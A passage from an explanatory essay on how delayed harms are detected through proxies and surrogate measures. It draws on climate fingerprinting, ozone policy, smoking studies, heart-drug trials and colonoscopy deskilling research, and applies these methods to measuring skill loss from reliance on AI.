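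They therefore looked for data in which the effects of the possible causes should differ most. Aerosols have their strongest effect in the northern summer, when there is more sunlight to reflect, and their quantity had grown steadily for about 50 years. The summer trends from 1946 to 1995 agreed closely with the simulations that combined greenhouse gases and aerosols. They were inconsistent with greenhouse gases alone at the 95% level, because the industrial north had warmed less than it did in those simulations. The Sun alone could be ruled out only at the 90% level, using data that ended in 1992. The 50-year summer trends were thus the best data for finding the cause of the change, although 30-year trends in annual temperature were the best for detecting it.

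Optimal weighting proved less reliable this time. Compared with using the unweighted predicted pattern, it improved the signal-to-noise ratio by up to 30% on some estimates of the noise but reduced it by 20% on another. Hegerl and colleagues blamed differences in how models simulate climate variation across decades. A poor estimate of the noise pattern usually just makes a detection test more likely to miss a real change. Errors can be more serious in attribution, where a wrong prediction of each cause's effects can lead researchers to identify the wrong cause. The study was open to such errors because it ignored the effect of aerosols on clouds, which may be as large as their direct effect, and used a highly uncertain record of the Sun's brightness.

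### The case for human influence today

Later work has dealt with much of the doubt about natural variability. Sippel and colleagues built fingerprints from models with low variability and tested them against models with high variability. They designed the fingerprints to respond as little as possible to natural swings lasting a decade or more, which made them somewhat less accurate. On a middle estimate of variability, it was extremely likely that at least 85% of the warming over 40 years had an external cause. The warming remained detectable even when they doubled the natural swings.

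That figure includes the effects of external causes such as volcanoes and the Sun as well as human activity. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) estimates the human share separately. The decade from 2016 to 2025 was 1.26°C warmer than the late 19th century, and the paper attributes 1.24°C of this to human activity, with a range of 1.0 to 1.5°C.

Human influence on the climate could have been detected much earlier with better instruments in the right place. Santer and colleagues simulated what would have been detectable if accurate temperature measurements of the whole atmosphere had begun in 1860. Cooling of the middle and upper stratosphere becomes detectable by about 1885, or by 1894 using measurements from the northern mid-latitudes alone. Warming in the troposphere emerges only in the second half of the 20th century, partly because human and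 natural patterns are more alike there, according to *A Thought Experiment Reveals the Fingerprints of Climate Change Came Early* (*Scientific American*). Nobody in 1860 could have measured the stratosphere or would have known to look there, but the gap of more than 60 years between the two signals shows how much the choice of proxy can matter, even when the cause and the start of monitoring are the same.

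### Ozone: agreement before certainty

The ozone layer in the stratosphere absorbs harmful ultraviolet light. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would release chlorine there and destroy ozone. *The emergence of human influence on the ozone layer by the 1960s* (Guan, Santer and colleagues, 2026) recounts that many people and some governments had phased out CFCs in spray cans by 1980. They acted on the proposed mechanism, before anyone had observed the loss.

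The theory that chlorofluorocarbons destroy ozone was correct, but it predicted a loss in the upper stratosphere and missed the most severe loss. In 1985 British scientists reported a deep seasonal hole much lower down, over Antarctica, which turned out to involve chemical reactions on the surfaces of cloud particles. When governments agreed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, scientists were still debating whether chlorine, air circulation or solar activity had caused the hole, and aircraft were still collecting the decisive measurements over Antarctica.

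The first version of the treaty required industrialised countries only to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. But it also required regular scientific reviews, and it let governments tighten the limits without negotiating a new treaty. As the evidence grew stronger, they agreed in 1990 to end CFC use by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline for industrialised countries to 1996. They also added chemicals that the original text had missed, including carbon tetrachloride, an industrial solvent. Guan and colleagues calculate that it supplied about 69% of the human contribution to ozone-destroying chlorine and bromine in the upper stratosphere in 1950, before CFCs were common.

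The study by Guan and colleagues also shows how a summary measure can hide an early loss. They simulated the atmosphere from 1950 and found that modern satellites would have detected ozone loss in 1957 in the tropical upper stratosphere, where natural variation is small. But policymakers have traditionally watched total column ozone, the amount in the whole depth of the atmosphere. Between 1950 and 1960, natural variation in this total was at least twice as large as the loss at every latitude, so the loss would have gone undetected. Ozone at different heights can change for different reasons, and the changes can cancel out in the total. Similarly, an average score across many skills could hide the decline of one skill.

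Proving that the treaty worked took far longer than negotiating it. In *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone*, Wang, Solomon and colleagues (2025) applied the fingerprint method to the recovery of the ozone hole. They were the first to show with high statistical confidence, which MIT News puts at 95%, that cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals were the main reason for the recovery. Their result came 38 years after the agreement, so governments that had waited for proof of success before tightening the limits would have waited until 2025. According to *Quantifying ozone recovery*, from the International Institute of Refrigeration, scientific advisers to the Protocol expect Antarctic ozone to return to its 1980 level in about 2066.

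### Smoking: a long lag with a comparison group

Lung cancer usually appears decades after a person starts smoking. In the United States, cigarette consumption per adult peaked in the early 1960s, but male deaths from lung cancer did not peak until around 1990. Researchers nevertheless identified the cause by the 1950s, because they could compare smokers with non-smokers.

In 1950 the British epidemiologists Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill published a comparison of lung cancer patients with other hospital patients of similar age. Only 2 of the 649 men with lung cancer were non-smokers, compared with 27 of the 649 men without it. This was a case-control study, which starts from the disease and looks back at past habits. Such studies are quick, but patients may misremember, and hospital patients may differ from the general population.

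Doll and Hill then began a cohort study, which records people's habits first and follows them to see who falls ill. In 1951 they sent a questionnaire to British doctors and received about 40,000 usable replies. In 1954 they reported that deaths from lung cancer rose with the amount smoked. Many of the doctors had been smoking since their youth, so a study lasting under three years could detect a harm that takes decades to develop.

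Non-smokers might have differed from smokers in some other way that affected their risk. The statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that genes might make people both inclined to smoke and prone to cancer. In 1959 Jerome Cornfield and colleagues showed how strong such a hidden factor would have to be. If smokers have nine times the risk of non-smokers and smoking itself is harmless, a hidden factor that explains the difference must be at least nine times as common among smokers. Nobody had found such a factor. The argument gave critics a specific threshold to meet, and it works for any harm with an exposed group and an unexposed one. It is weaker when the difference in risk is small, because a hidden factor needs to be only 1.2 times as common in the exposed group to explain a risk that is 20% higher.

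Doll and his successors followed the doctors for 50 years and found that lifelong smokers died about ten years earlier than non-smokers. Those who stopped at 40 regained about nine of those years, so smokers could still act on late evidence, though it came too late for many.

### Applying these methods to social risks

Lucarini and Chekroun suggest that fingerprinting could extend to finance and the quantitative social sciences. Hu and colleagues say that testing the method requires observable variables, equations that govern them, drivers that change them and random noise. A study of how AI affects human skills has observable variables and plenty of noise, but is much weaker on governing equations and drivers.

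No agreed equations describe how delegating a task changes a person's ability to do it, let alone how this spreads through a profession, so researchers cannot credibly simulate a society without AI. They could build a model, but anyone who disputed its assumptions would also dispute its results. Two economists might reasonably disagree even about the direction of an effect, whereas climate modellers in the 1990s mostly disagreed about its size.

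The records are also short and disturbed by other events. PISA began only in 2000, and its later rounds coincide with smartphones and a pandemic as well as AI. This removes most of the benefit of optimal weighting, which requires a covariance matrix. For 30 countries, that matrix contains 465 separate numbers, too many to estimate from fewer than a dozen rounds of testing. Hegerl and colleagues had the same problem with a thousand simulated years, which contain only about 33 separate 30-year trends and 20 separate 50-year trends. They therefore reduced their maps to ten basic patterns for the 30-year trends and six for the 50-year trends. With a handful of test rounds, simple weights chosen in advance are safer than weights calculated from the data.

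The lack of a single driver is also a difficulty, though temperature has several drivers too, including greenhouse gases, aerosols, volcanoes and the Sun. But scientists can express each of these in the same unit, watts per square metre, and their effects roughly add up. AI tools, school reforms and changes in how people read have no common unit, and they probably interact. For example, a student may lose more from using a chatbot if the school has also dropped written exams. Lucarini and Chekroun warn that strong interactions distort the estimates, and that the method may fail near a tipping point, where a warning would be most valuable.

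Several of the steps still carry over. Before the data arrive, researchers can write down a mechanism, the pattern it predicts, and the patterns that rival causes should produce. For AI-related skill loss, the predicted pattern might be a larger decline in the tasks people delegate most. Researchers can also test every serious rival instead of stopping at the first explanation that fits, and look for groups and skills where the data are less noisy.

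They can also start measuring the driver now. For AI this would be a record of who uses which tools, for which tasks and how often, much as Šucha proposes. Like Keeling's measurements, it would not show harm at first, but without it later researchers would not know how much people had used AI. Old exam scripts and archived work are a partial equivalent of ice cores, and examiners could mark them again by today's standards. But they cover only what people happened to keep, and no archive shows how well an accountant in 2015 could have spotted an error in a machine's work.

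The best substitute for a climate model may be the approach used for smoking. AI use is still uneven enough for a cohort study to compare light and heavy users, and researchers could use Cornfield's reasoning to work out how large a hidden difference between the two groups would have to be to explain the results. This comparison will become harder as AI use spreads, and it would miss any harm that affects users and non-users alike.

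Even good evidence may not lead to action. Hegerl and colleagues reported significant warming in 1996, and the case for human influence has grown much stronger since. Yet Forster and colleagues report that greenhouse gas emissions averaged an all-time high of 54.6 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year between 2015 and 2024. Growth in carbon dioxide emissions does appear to be slowing. Emissions of ozone-depleting gases, by contrast, have fallen substantially since the 1990s. For decades, governments have had stronger evidence on climate than they had when they acted on ozone, so the strength of the evidence cannot explain the difference.

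The cost of responding explains more of the difference between the ozone and climate responses. A few companies made CFCs, and they could develop substitutes. Fossil fuels powered most of the world economy, and replacing them meant rebuilding power stations, vehicles and factories. Fingerprinting shortened the evidence lag L in the inequality L + A < N, but not the response time A. Reliance on AI may come to resemble reliance on fossil fuels more than reliance on CFCs, since AI is spreading through many industries at once.

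## Testing whether a proxy stands in for the outcome

A proxy can shorten the wait for evidence, as ocean heat does for global warming, but only if a change in the proxy is good evidence of a change in the outcome. Medical researchers have long checked this, because they often can't wait years to learn whether a treatment prolongs life. They hope to find a surrogate, a proxy through which the whole effect of a treatment on the outcome passes, and some of their mistakes in choosing one have killed patients.

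### The heart-rhythm drugs

In the 1980s, doctors knew that people who had many irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly. *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) put the increase in the risk of cardiac death at almost fourfold. Three new drugs suppressed the irregular beats, so it seemed obvious they would save lives. More than 200,000 people a year eventually took them in the United States.

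A few sceptics wanted a trial with deaths as the outcome. According to NIH's *Be Skeptical About Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints* (2018), many doctors thought the drugs so clearly worked that giving some patients a placebo would be unethical. The sceptics got their trial, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which randomly assigned 755 patients to one of two drugs, encainide or flecainide, and 743 to a placebo. The organisers stopped this part of the trial early, after patients had spent an average of ten months in it. In the final count, 63 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 on the placebo. Later results showed that the third drug, moricizine, also raised the risk of death.

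Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox, which *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* defines as a case where a treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate is associated with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. Doctors had good evidence that irregular heartbeats predicted death and that the drugs reduced irregular heartbeats, but no evidence that reducing them with these drugs would prevent deaths.

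### Prentice's condition

The statistician Ross Prentice set out in 1989 what a surrogate has to satisfy. Once the surrogate is known, the cause must tell us nothing more about the outcome. Write Y for the outcome, S for the surrogate, X for background characteristics such as age, and W for exposure to the cause, with 1 for exposed people and 0 for the rest. For averages, the condition is

E[Y | S, X, W = 1] = E[Y | S, X, W = 0].

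Exposed and unexposed people with the same surrogate value and the same background must have the same average outcome. Suppose the surrogate is an accountant's score on a test without AI, and the outcome is how well they could take over the work in ten years. Two accountants of the same age with the same score should, on average, be equally able to take over the work, even if only one of them uses AI. If AI use also makes people less willing to question a computer's answer, and the test doesn't measure this, the condition fails.

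A proxy can correlate with an outcome without being able to stand in for it. Fleming and DeMets describe four ways a well-correlated proxy can mislead. The proxy may be a symptom that plays no part in causing the outcome. The disease may do its damage through several routes, while the treatment blocks only the one that runs through the proxy. The treatment may work through a route that bypasses the proxy, so the proxy doesn't capture that effect. Or the treatment may have side effects unrelated to the disease, which Fleming and DeMets consider the most important possibility.

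Cholesterol illustrates the last of these. Fleming and DeMets cite a review of 50 trials in which various treatments lowered cholesterol by an average of 10% and deaths from coronary heart disease by 9%. Deaths from other causes rose by 24%, and total mortality ended up 1% higher. A later trial of simvastatin, a different drug, lowered cholesterol by 25% and total mortality by 30%. Whether a proxy works can therefore depend on what changed it. Even if researchers showed that test scores capture the long-term harm from school closures, they would still have to show that the scores capture the long-term harm from AI.

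Prentice's condition can also fail when the cause acts on the outcome only through the surrogate. Chen (2026), in *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?*, gives an example that can be adapted to skills. Suppose a person's test score equals their aptitude, minus 1 if they use AI, and their later performance equals their score plus their aptitude. Among people with the same score, AI users have aptitude 1 point higher, so they later perform better. In data from before AI, score and aptitude are equal, so each additional point of score goes with 2 more points of performance. An analyst who sees AI lower scores by 1 point would therefore predict a 2-point loss in performance, when the true loss is 1 point.

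Most proxies and outcomes probably share hidden causes like aptitude. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (Bibaut, Kallus and Lal, 2024) gives the example of a streaming service, where people with more free time both watch more and keep their subscriptions longer, so the service will tend to overestimate how many subscribers it can retain by getting people to watch more.

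### Comparability

Researchers usually learn the link between surrogate and outcome from old data that include both, then apply it to new data that include only the surrogate. This requires a second condition, comparability, which holds when people with the same surrogate value and background have the same average outcome in the old and new data. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) treats surrogacy and comparability as two kinds of stability. Surrogacy means the link is the same for exposed and unexposed people, and comparability means it is the same in the old and new settings.

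Hsiao and Parast (2026), in *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience*, consider it unrealistic to assume that the link between a proxy and its outcome stays the same even between two clinical trials, because the patients and the way doctors give the treatment may differ. The assumption is even weaker over decades of social change. For example, an accountant with a middling score in 2010 could have asked a colleague for help when the software failed, but someone with the same score in 2040 may have nobody to ask.

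### The surrogate index

One proxy rarely captures every route from a cause to an outcome. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) combine several proxies into a single prediction of the outcome. They use an older dataset that contains the proxies and the long-term outcome, but need not show who was exposed to the cause. They also use a newer dataset that contains exposure and the proxies, but not the outcome, which hasn't happened yet.

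The first step is to use the old data to estimate the average outcome for each combination of proxies and background characteristics. This estimate is the surrogate index:

μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x].

The next step is to calculate μ for every person in the new data, which gives each of them a predicted outcome. The last step is to compare the averages. If chance decided who was exposed, the estimated long-term effect τ is

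τ = (average μ among exposed people) − (average μ among unexposed people).

Without random assignment, analysts also have to adjust for background differences between the two groups and assume that no important ones remain.

As a hypothetical example, let A be a score for doing a task without AI and B a score for spotting errors in a machine's work. (A is not the response time from the earlier inequality.) In the old data, the best prediction of later performance is

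20 + 0.5 × A + 0.3 × B.

A new study finds that AI use lowers A by 4 points and B by 2. The predicted effect on later performance is 0.5 × (−4) + 0.3 × (−2) = −2.6. The 20 cancels because it is the same for both groups.

The prediction is wrong if AI also affects performance in a way that neither score measures. For example, if AI frees up time for people to learn other parts of the job, and this adds 1 point, the true effect is −1.6. The table shows this and some other possibilities.

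| What is true in the new data | True effect |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold | −2.6 |
| Another route adds 1 point | −1.6 |
| Another route adds 3 points | +0.4 |
| Everyone performs 5 points worse than their scores predict | −2.6 |
| Each point of A is worth 0.3 instead of 0.5 | −1.8 |

If the other route adds 3 points, scores fall while performance improves, which is a surrogate paradox in reverse. The last two rows both show failures of comparability. A uniform shift does no damage because it affects both groups equally, but an error in the value of a point matters, especially when the cause has a large effect on the proxies.

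Adding proxies makes the surrogacy condition more plausible. In Athey and colleagues' example of an online advertisement, clicks alone would make clickbait look successful, but clicks and time spent on the website together better predict who will buy something. Using several different tests likewise gives some protection against teaching to the test.

Nobody can check the conditions from these two datasets alone, because neither contains both the exposure and the outcome. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (Hung and Chen, 2026) shows how to correct for some hidden common causes by using extra measurements related to them, such as ability tests taken before a training programme. But this method still depends on assuming that the exposure affects the outcome only through the surrogates.

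### Tests against known outcomes

The best check is to apply the method to an experiment whose long-term result is known. Athey and colleagues did this with GAIN, a Californian programme that helped people on welfare find work. A randomised trial in Riverside in the late 1980s compared 4,405 people in the programme with 1,040 who were not eligible for its services. Over the next nine years, the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points.

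Athey and colleagues set the long-term Riverside results aside and tried to predict them. Their surrogates were employment, earnings and welfare receipt in the first six quarters, and they used data on 13,725 people in three other parts of California to estimate how these were linked to long-term employment. The surrogate index gave an effect of 6.1 points, very close to the true result, with seven and a half fewer years of data. Assuming that the effect in the first six quarters would last gave 11.7 points, which was too high because the programme's benefits faded.

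According to the abstract, the standard errors were 35% smaller than with the full nine years of data. The detailed results show a larger reduction, from 1.2 points to 0.6. The prediction can be more precise than the real outcome because the index leaves out later changes in people's working lives that are unrelated to the programme. This gain in precision depends on the surrogacy condition.

Because they had the hidden data, Athey and colleagues could also test the conditions directly. Surrogacy clearly failed when they used surrogates from only one quarter, and the index predicted an effect of just 1.1 points. With six quarters, they found no sign of a violation of surrogacy, but comparability still failed. Employment rates in Riverside were about 1 point lower than among similar people elsewhere with the same surrogates, and the difference was statistically significant. The prediction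 was still accurate, probably because much of this difference was the harmless, uniform kind.

However, the result depended mostly on the assumptions. Without surrogacy, the same six quarters of data are compatible with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points, and without comparability, the range is −7.6 to +19.4. Both ranges include zero, so neither establishes whether the programme helped or harmed.

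The method was less accurate when researchers tested it on nine long-running randomised trials in development economics. It underestimated positive long-term effects by an average of 0.05 standard deviations, whichever statistical technique they used. They suspect this was because some important proxies were missing and the prediction models were imperfect. They found no evidence that the error was smaller where the proxies predicted the outcome better in past data, so a good fit to past data is weak evidence that the method will be accurate. If the method also underestimates harmful effects, people who use it as a warning system will tend to underestimate the risk.

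Online platforms have far more experience with short-term proxies, since the largest run tens of thousands of experiments a year. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. The participants largely agreed that an effect rarely changes direction between the short and the long run. For example, researchers at Netflix found that in 200 experiments, the decision after two weeks would have matched the one after two months 95% of the time.

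The exceptions often involve quality. Facebook weakened its filters against clickbait and similar material for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube showed fewer "trashy" videos, watch time fell at first but was higher than the comparison group's after three months. AI assistance could have an early benefit and a later harm, as at Facebook, if it first raises output and then erodes skill. A two-month "long run" is also very short compared with a career.

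### Failures too small to detect

Some violations of the surrogacy assumption are large enough to make an estimate unreliable but too small for a test to detect reliably. Chen studied experiments in which the outcome is already known for some participants. An analyst can then compare the surrogate index with an estimate that uses those real outcomes, and treat a large gap as a warning. In simulations with 10,000 people and known outcomes for a fifth of them, the index's confidence intervals were unreliable but the test usually missed the problem when between 9% and 37% of the total effect bypassed the surrogate. With 100,000 people, the range was 3% to 16%.

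The same thing happened with real data from a marketing experiment on 64,000 customers. The surrogate index was off by about 25%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect only 7% of the time. The test detected a problem in only 11% of cases. Passing such a test is therefore weak evidence that a surrogate is valid.

Other recent methods allow for the possibility that surrogacy fails. *Causal Effect Estimation Under Uncertain Statistical Surrogacy* (Liu, Levis and colleagues, 2026) starts from an estimate that doesn't assume surrogacy and uses the surrogates only when this appears to reduce the total error. Hsiao and Parast estimate the probability of a surrogate paradox in a new study. They measure how much the link between surrogate and outcome varied across earlier studies, simulate the new study many times with similar variation, and count how often the treatment is harmful.

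All these methods need some data on real outcomes. The gold standard in medicine is to compare effects on the surrogate with effects on the outcome across many completed trials. *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices* (Stijven and Gilbert, 2026) points out that even then, the conclusion applies only to trials of the same kind. A surrogate that works for one set of COVID-19 vaccines may not work for vaccines with a different mechanism.

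### Harms that have never run their course

No society has yet lost its ability to run its own affairs through reliance on AI, so nobody can estimate the weights in a surrogate index for this outcome or test whether they are stable. Without those weights, nobody can calculate a precise figure like the −2.6 in the example.

Even without outcome data, researchers can use judgement to assess whether a proxy might mislead them. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists three questions from the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele. Might the cause affect the outcome by another route? Might something else explain the association between proxy and outcome? Might the cause change the proxy in different people from those in whom the proxy affects the outcome? If the answer to all three is "probably not", the proxy is more trustworthy.

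Average scores on a test without AI do poorly on all three. AI could affect a profession's resilience by other routes, for instance by making good teaching cheaper. Aptitude affects both scores and later performance. The third problem, which is easy to overlook, is that the average can hide a decline among the members who train newcomers. Suppose a profession has 90 ordinary members and 10 trainers, and AI tutoring raises the ordinary members' scores by 2 points while heavy reliance on AI lowers the trainers' scores by 8. The average rises by 1 point. If the next generation's skill depends on the trainers, the profession declines while its average score improves. Reporting the trainers' scores separately would reveal this.

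### Evidence for each link

Without outcome data, researchers can divide the path from AI use to the final harm into links and test each one. AI use may reduce practice, less practice may lower skill, lower skill may make people worse at taking over when a system fails, and a profession full of such people may be unable to recover. Trials lasting weeks or months can test the first three links.

The evidence for each link should come from experiments. Before CAST, experiments had shown that the drugs reduced irregular heartbeats, but only correlation linked fewer irregular beats to fewer deaths. Bibaut and colleagues suggest using many past randomised experiments to learn how the outcome responds when an intervention changes the proxy. For skills, researchers could randomly assign some professionals to extra practice without AI, then test whether they cope better in a simulated breakdown.

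Errors multiply along a chain of estimates. Suppose that AI use cuts practice by 10 hours a month, that each lost hour lowers a test score by 0.2 points, and that each lost point lowers the chance of a successful takeover by 3 percentage points. The predicted loss is 10 × 0.2 × 3 = 6 percentage points. If the true value of each figure could be up to 50% lower or higher, the true loss could be anywhere from about 0.75 to 20 percentage points. The chain also leaves out any other way AI use could affect takeovers that nobody has thought of.

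Philosophers of medicine often cite the heart-rhythm drugs as proof that statistical evidence is better than reasoning about mechanisms. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* discusses an objection by the philosopher Holman, who argues that the drug industry's financial interests distorted the evidence, so the case doesn't show that reasoning about mechanisms is worse in general. Climate scientists reasoned about mechanisms successfully, but they had tested physical laws for most of the links in their causal chain. No tested law or experiment supports the last link in the AI chain, from many unskilled individuals to a society that cannot recover.

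### The example of aviation

Another substitute is to study a similar change that has already gone further. Airline pilots have relied heavily on automation for decades, and simulators can test their skills without it. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. As in the aviation research described earlier, the pilots' manual skills held up well, even when they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next step in navigation and recognising failed instruments. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

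The study was small and had no comparison group of pilots who had never used automation. But it suggests that a test of diagnosing faults could give an earlier warning than a test of routine manual work, which might show nothing wrong. The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, which killed all 228 people on board, shows why diagnosis matters. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew failed to recognise that the aircraft had stalled.

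Aviation also shows that a loss of skill does not always mean a worse outcome. Flying became far safer over the same decades, partly because automation prevents many accidents that human error would otherwise cause. In terms of the worked example, the effect through the other route outweighed the effect of lost skill. Someone who treated pilots' unaided skills as a surrogate for passenger safety would have wrongly predicted that flying would become more dangerous.

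The comparison with AI is weak in several respects. Airline pilots regularly have to prove their skills in a simulator, and in 2013 the US aviation regulator urged airlines to let them fly manually more often. Most professions that use AI have no equivalent tests or guidance. The pilots in the simulator study had also learned to fly before they came to rely on automation, so the results are little evidence about never-skilling. Aviation also has not passed a point of no return, so we cannot learn from it what one looks like.

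More cases would help, as long as researchers don't choose only disasters. A fair list would include the Finnish accountants, who lost a skill and relearned it, and mental arithmetic, which declined without obvious harm. Researchers could then use some cases to predict the others, much as Athey and colleagues used three parts of California to predict a fourth. This would be a rough check at best, because the cases are so few and so different from each other.

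### Agreement among proxies

The remaining substitute is to check whether proxies with different weaknesses agree. Scores on a voluntary test may fall because people stop trying. Supervisors may report declining skills because they are nostalgic. Recovery after software failures may slow because the software has become more complicated. If all three measures get worse together, a real loss of skill is a better explanation than three unrelated causes occurring at the same time.

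Suppose that the initial probability of a serious loss of skill is 20%, and that each proxy has a 70% chance of worsening if the loss is real and a 30% chance if it is not. One worsening proxy raises the probability to 37%. Three independent ones raise it to 76%. But if all three depend on the same flawed survey, the probability stays close to 37%, because the second and third add little new evidence.

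Disagreement between proxies is also useful. If practice scores rise while exam scores fall, that suggests the practice scores measure the tool as well as the person using it. Proxies can also go wrong together, for example if people start to treat them as targets.

Even if many proxies agree, they can only confirm that skill is falling, not that the fall will lead to the final harm. In CAST, three different ways of counting irregular heartbeats would all have shown improvement, but patients would still have died.

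Analysts can at least work out how wrong their assumptions would have to be to overturn a conclusion. Athey and colleagues show that if the effect that bypasses the surrogates is at most c, the true effect lies within c of the estimate. In the worked example, a critic who believes that AI does no harm overall would have to identify an offsetting effect of at least 2.6 points through another route. Cornfield made the same kind of argument about smoking. Analysts can then debate whether a violation of that size is plausible, rather than whether the assumptions hold perfectly. Using this argument for AI would first require believable weights, which today could only come from analogues and expert judgement.

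The participants in the workshop on online platforms concluded that there is no substitute for a well-run long-term experiment. A profession could begin one now by randomly assigning some trainees to learn without AI and others to learn with it, then following all of them for twenty years. By year five, it could check whether first-year scores had predicted fifth-year performance equally well in both groups. If they had not, the profession would know early that those scores were a poor surrogate.

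## Measuring what people can do without AI

A trial that follows trainees for twenty years would need to measure regularly what they can do without AI. Researchers can do this with a withdrawal test, in which they take the AI tool away and measure performance. They then compare the result with a baseline from before people had the tool, or with the results of a group that never had it.

A baseline can mislead if something else has changed in the meantime, and a comparison group can mislead if it was different from the start. The best design has both. Suppose AI users' average unassisted score falls from 70 to 64 over three years, while non-users' falls from 70 to 68 because of cuts in teaching hours. The estimated effect of AI is

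(64 − 70) − (68 − 70) = −4 points.

A baseline alone would have blamed AI for all 6 points. The estimate still assumes that both groups would have changed equally without AI.

### Why assisted work hides lost skill

Suppose a reviewer finds 60% of the errors in a set of accounts, an AI tool finds 80%, and the tool does equally well on the errors the reviewer misses. Together they miss 0.4 × 0.2 = 8% of the errors and find 92%. If the reviewer's own rate halves to 30%, the pair still find 86%. If the tool has meanwhile improved from 80% to 90%, they find 93%. The firm's error records would then show a slight improvement, even though a withdrawal test would show that the reviewer alone finds half as many errors as before.

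The information scientist Kevin Crowston, quoted in Lenharo's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026), describes such people as "basically borrowing skills from the AI". The same thing happens in education. In an experiment in *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026), researchers randomly chose which of 153 students on a mathematical proof course would get an AI homework assistant early. Those students scored 2.56 points higher on their homework than the others. In the next exam, taken without AI, they averaged 70.0 and the others 71.5, which was not a statistically significant difference. They had not lost any skill, but a teacher who saw only the homework marks would have thought they were learning more than the others.

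Records of AI use have a similar limitation. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, points out that these records show tasks and outputs but not whether users are getting better at doing the tasks on their own.

### Doctors who already had the skill

The best-known withdrawal test in a workplace involves colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. Doctors look for and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. Patients whose doctors have higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. AI tools can help by marking suspicious growths on the screen.

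Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy between 25 November and 14 December 2021. After that, the software switched on or off automatically according to the date. They compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before and after the introduction, from 8 September 2021 to 9 March 2022, leaving out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the tool arrived. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

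The study had a baseline but no control group of centres that never introduced AI, so anything else that changed that winter could explain the fall. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to see patients from the waiting list. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, 734 of them with AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre España (2025), raised the possibility that the heavier workload was responsible. However, the totals leave out screening examinations, so the doctors' overall workload probably rose by less than these figures did. Data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel could show whether they were rushing, but Budzyń and colleagues had none. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers this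 an important gap.

The patients also changed. More of them were men, which should have raised the detection rate, but their median age fell from 62 to 59, which should have lowered it. Adjusting for age and sex made almost no difference to the result. The researchers could not fully adjust for why patients needed the examination, because they did not know the reason for more than a third of patients.

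Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points. Yet the Polish doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations with AI, compared with 28.4% before they had it, though this difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI because the doctors in them had already become worse at working without it. But a change in patients or workload could also have lowered detection both with and without AI, and the study had no control group to rule this out.

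Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They had almost 28 years' experience on average, and skills built over that long are unlikely to fade in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused when it is off. That would still be bad for patients, but doctors could probably recover from it much faster than from a real loss of skill.

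A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such decline. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. It measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a less well-validated measure that does not require laboratory analysis. The rate went from 28.3% before AI to 27.2% after it among the six experienced doctors, and from 31.9% to 36.3% among the seven less experienced doctors. Neither change was statistically significant after adjustment.

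Given the number of examinations, a simple significance test would have had about a 90% chance of detecting a 6-point fall among the experienced doctors, so the result is fairly good evidence against a fall of that size. The chance was only about 60% for the less experienced doctors. The trial again had no control group, so ordinary learning during the trial could have hidden a loss. The experienced doctors also did no better with AI than without it, which may mean they never relied on it much.

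The Polish and Norwegian results could both be right. When researchers measured the doctors' unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm may disappear after doctors stop using the tool. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, told Lenharo that researchers need more evidence to confirm the Polish finding.

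Research at a Japanese centre also found no decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) covers 4,712 colonoscopies performed between 2021 and 2023 in a building where half the rooms had AI. A 2026 commentary by the same authors puts the number of doctors at 53. Doctors with high detection rates continued to improve in the rooms without AI, and those with low rates stayed about the same. Pedersen and colleagues caution that three years is long enough for doctors to improve through experience alone.

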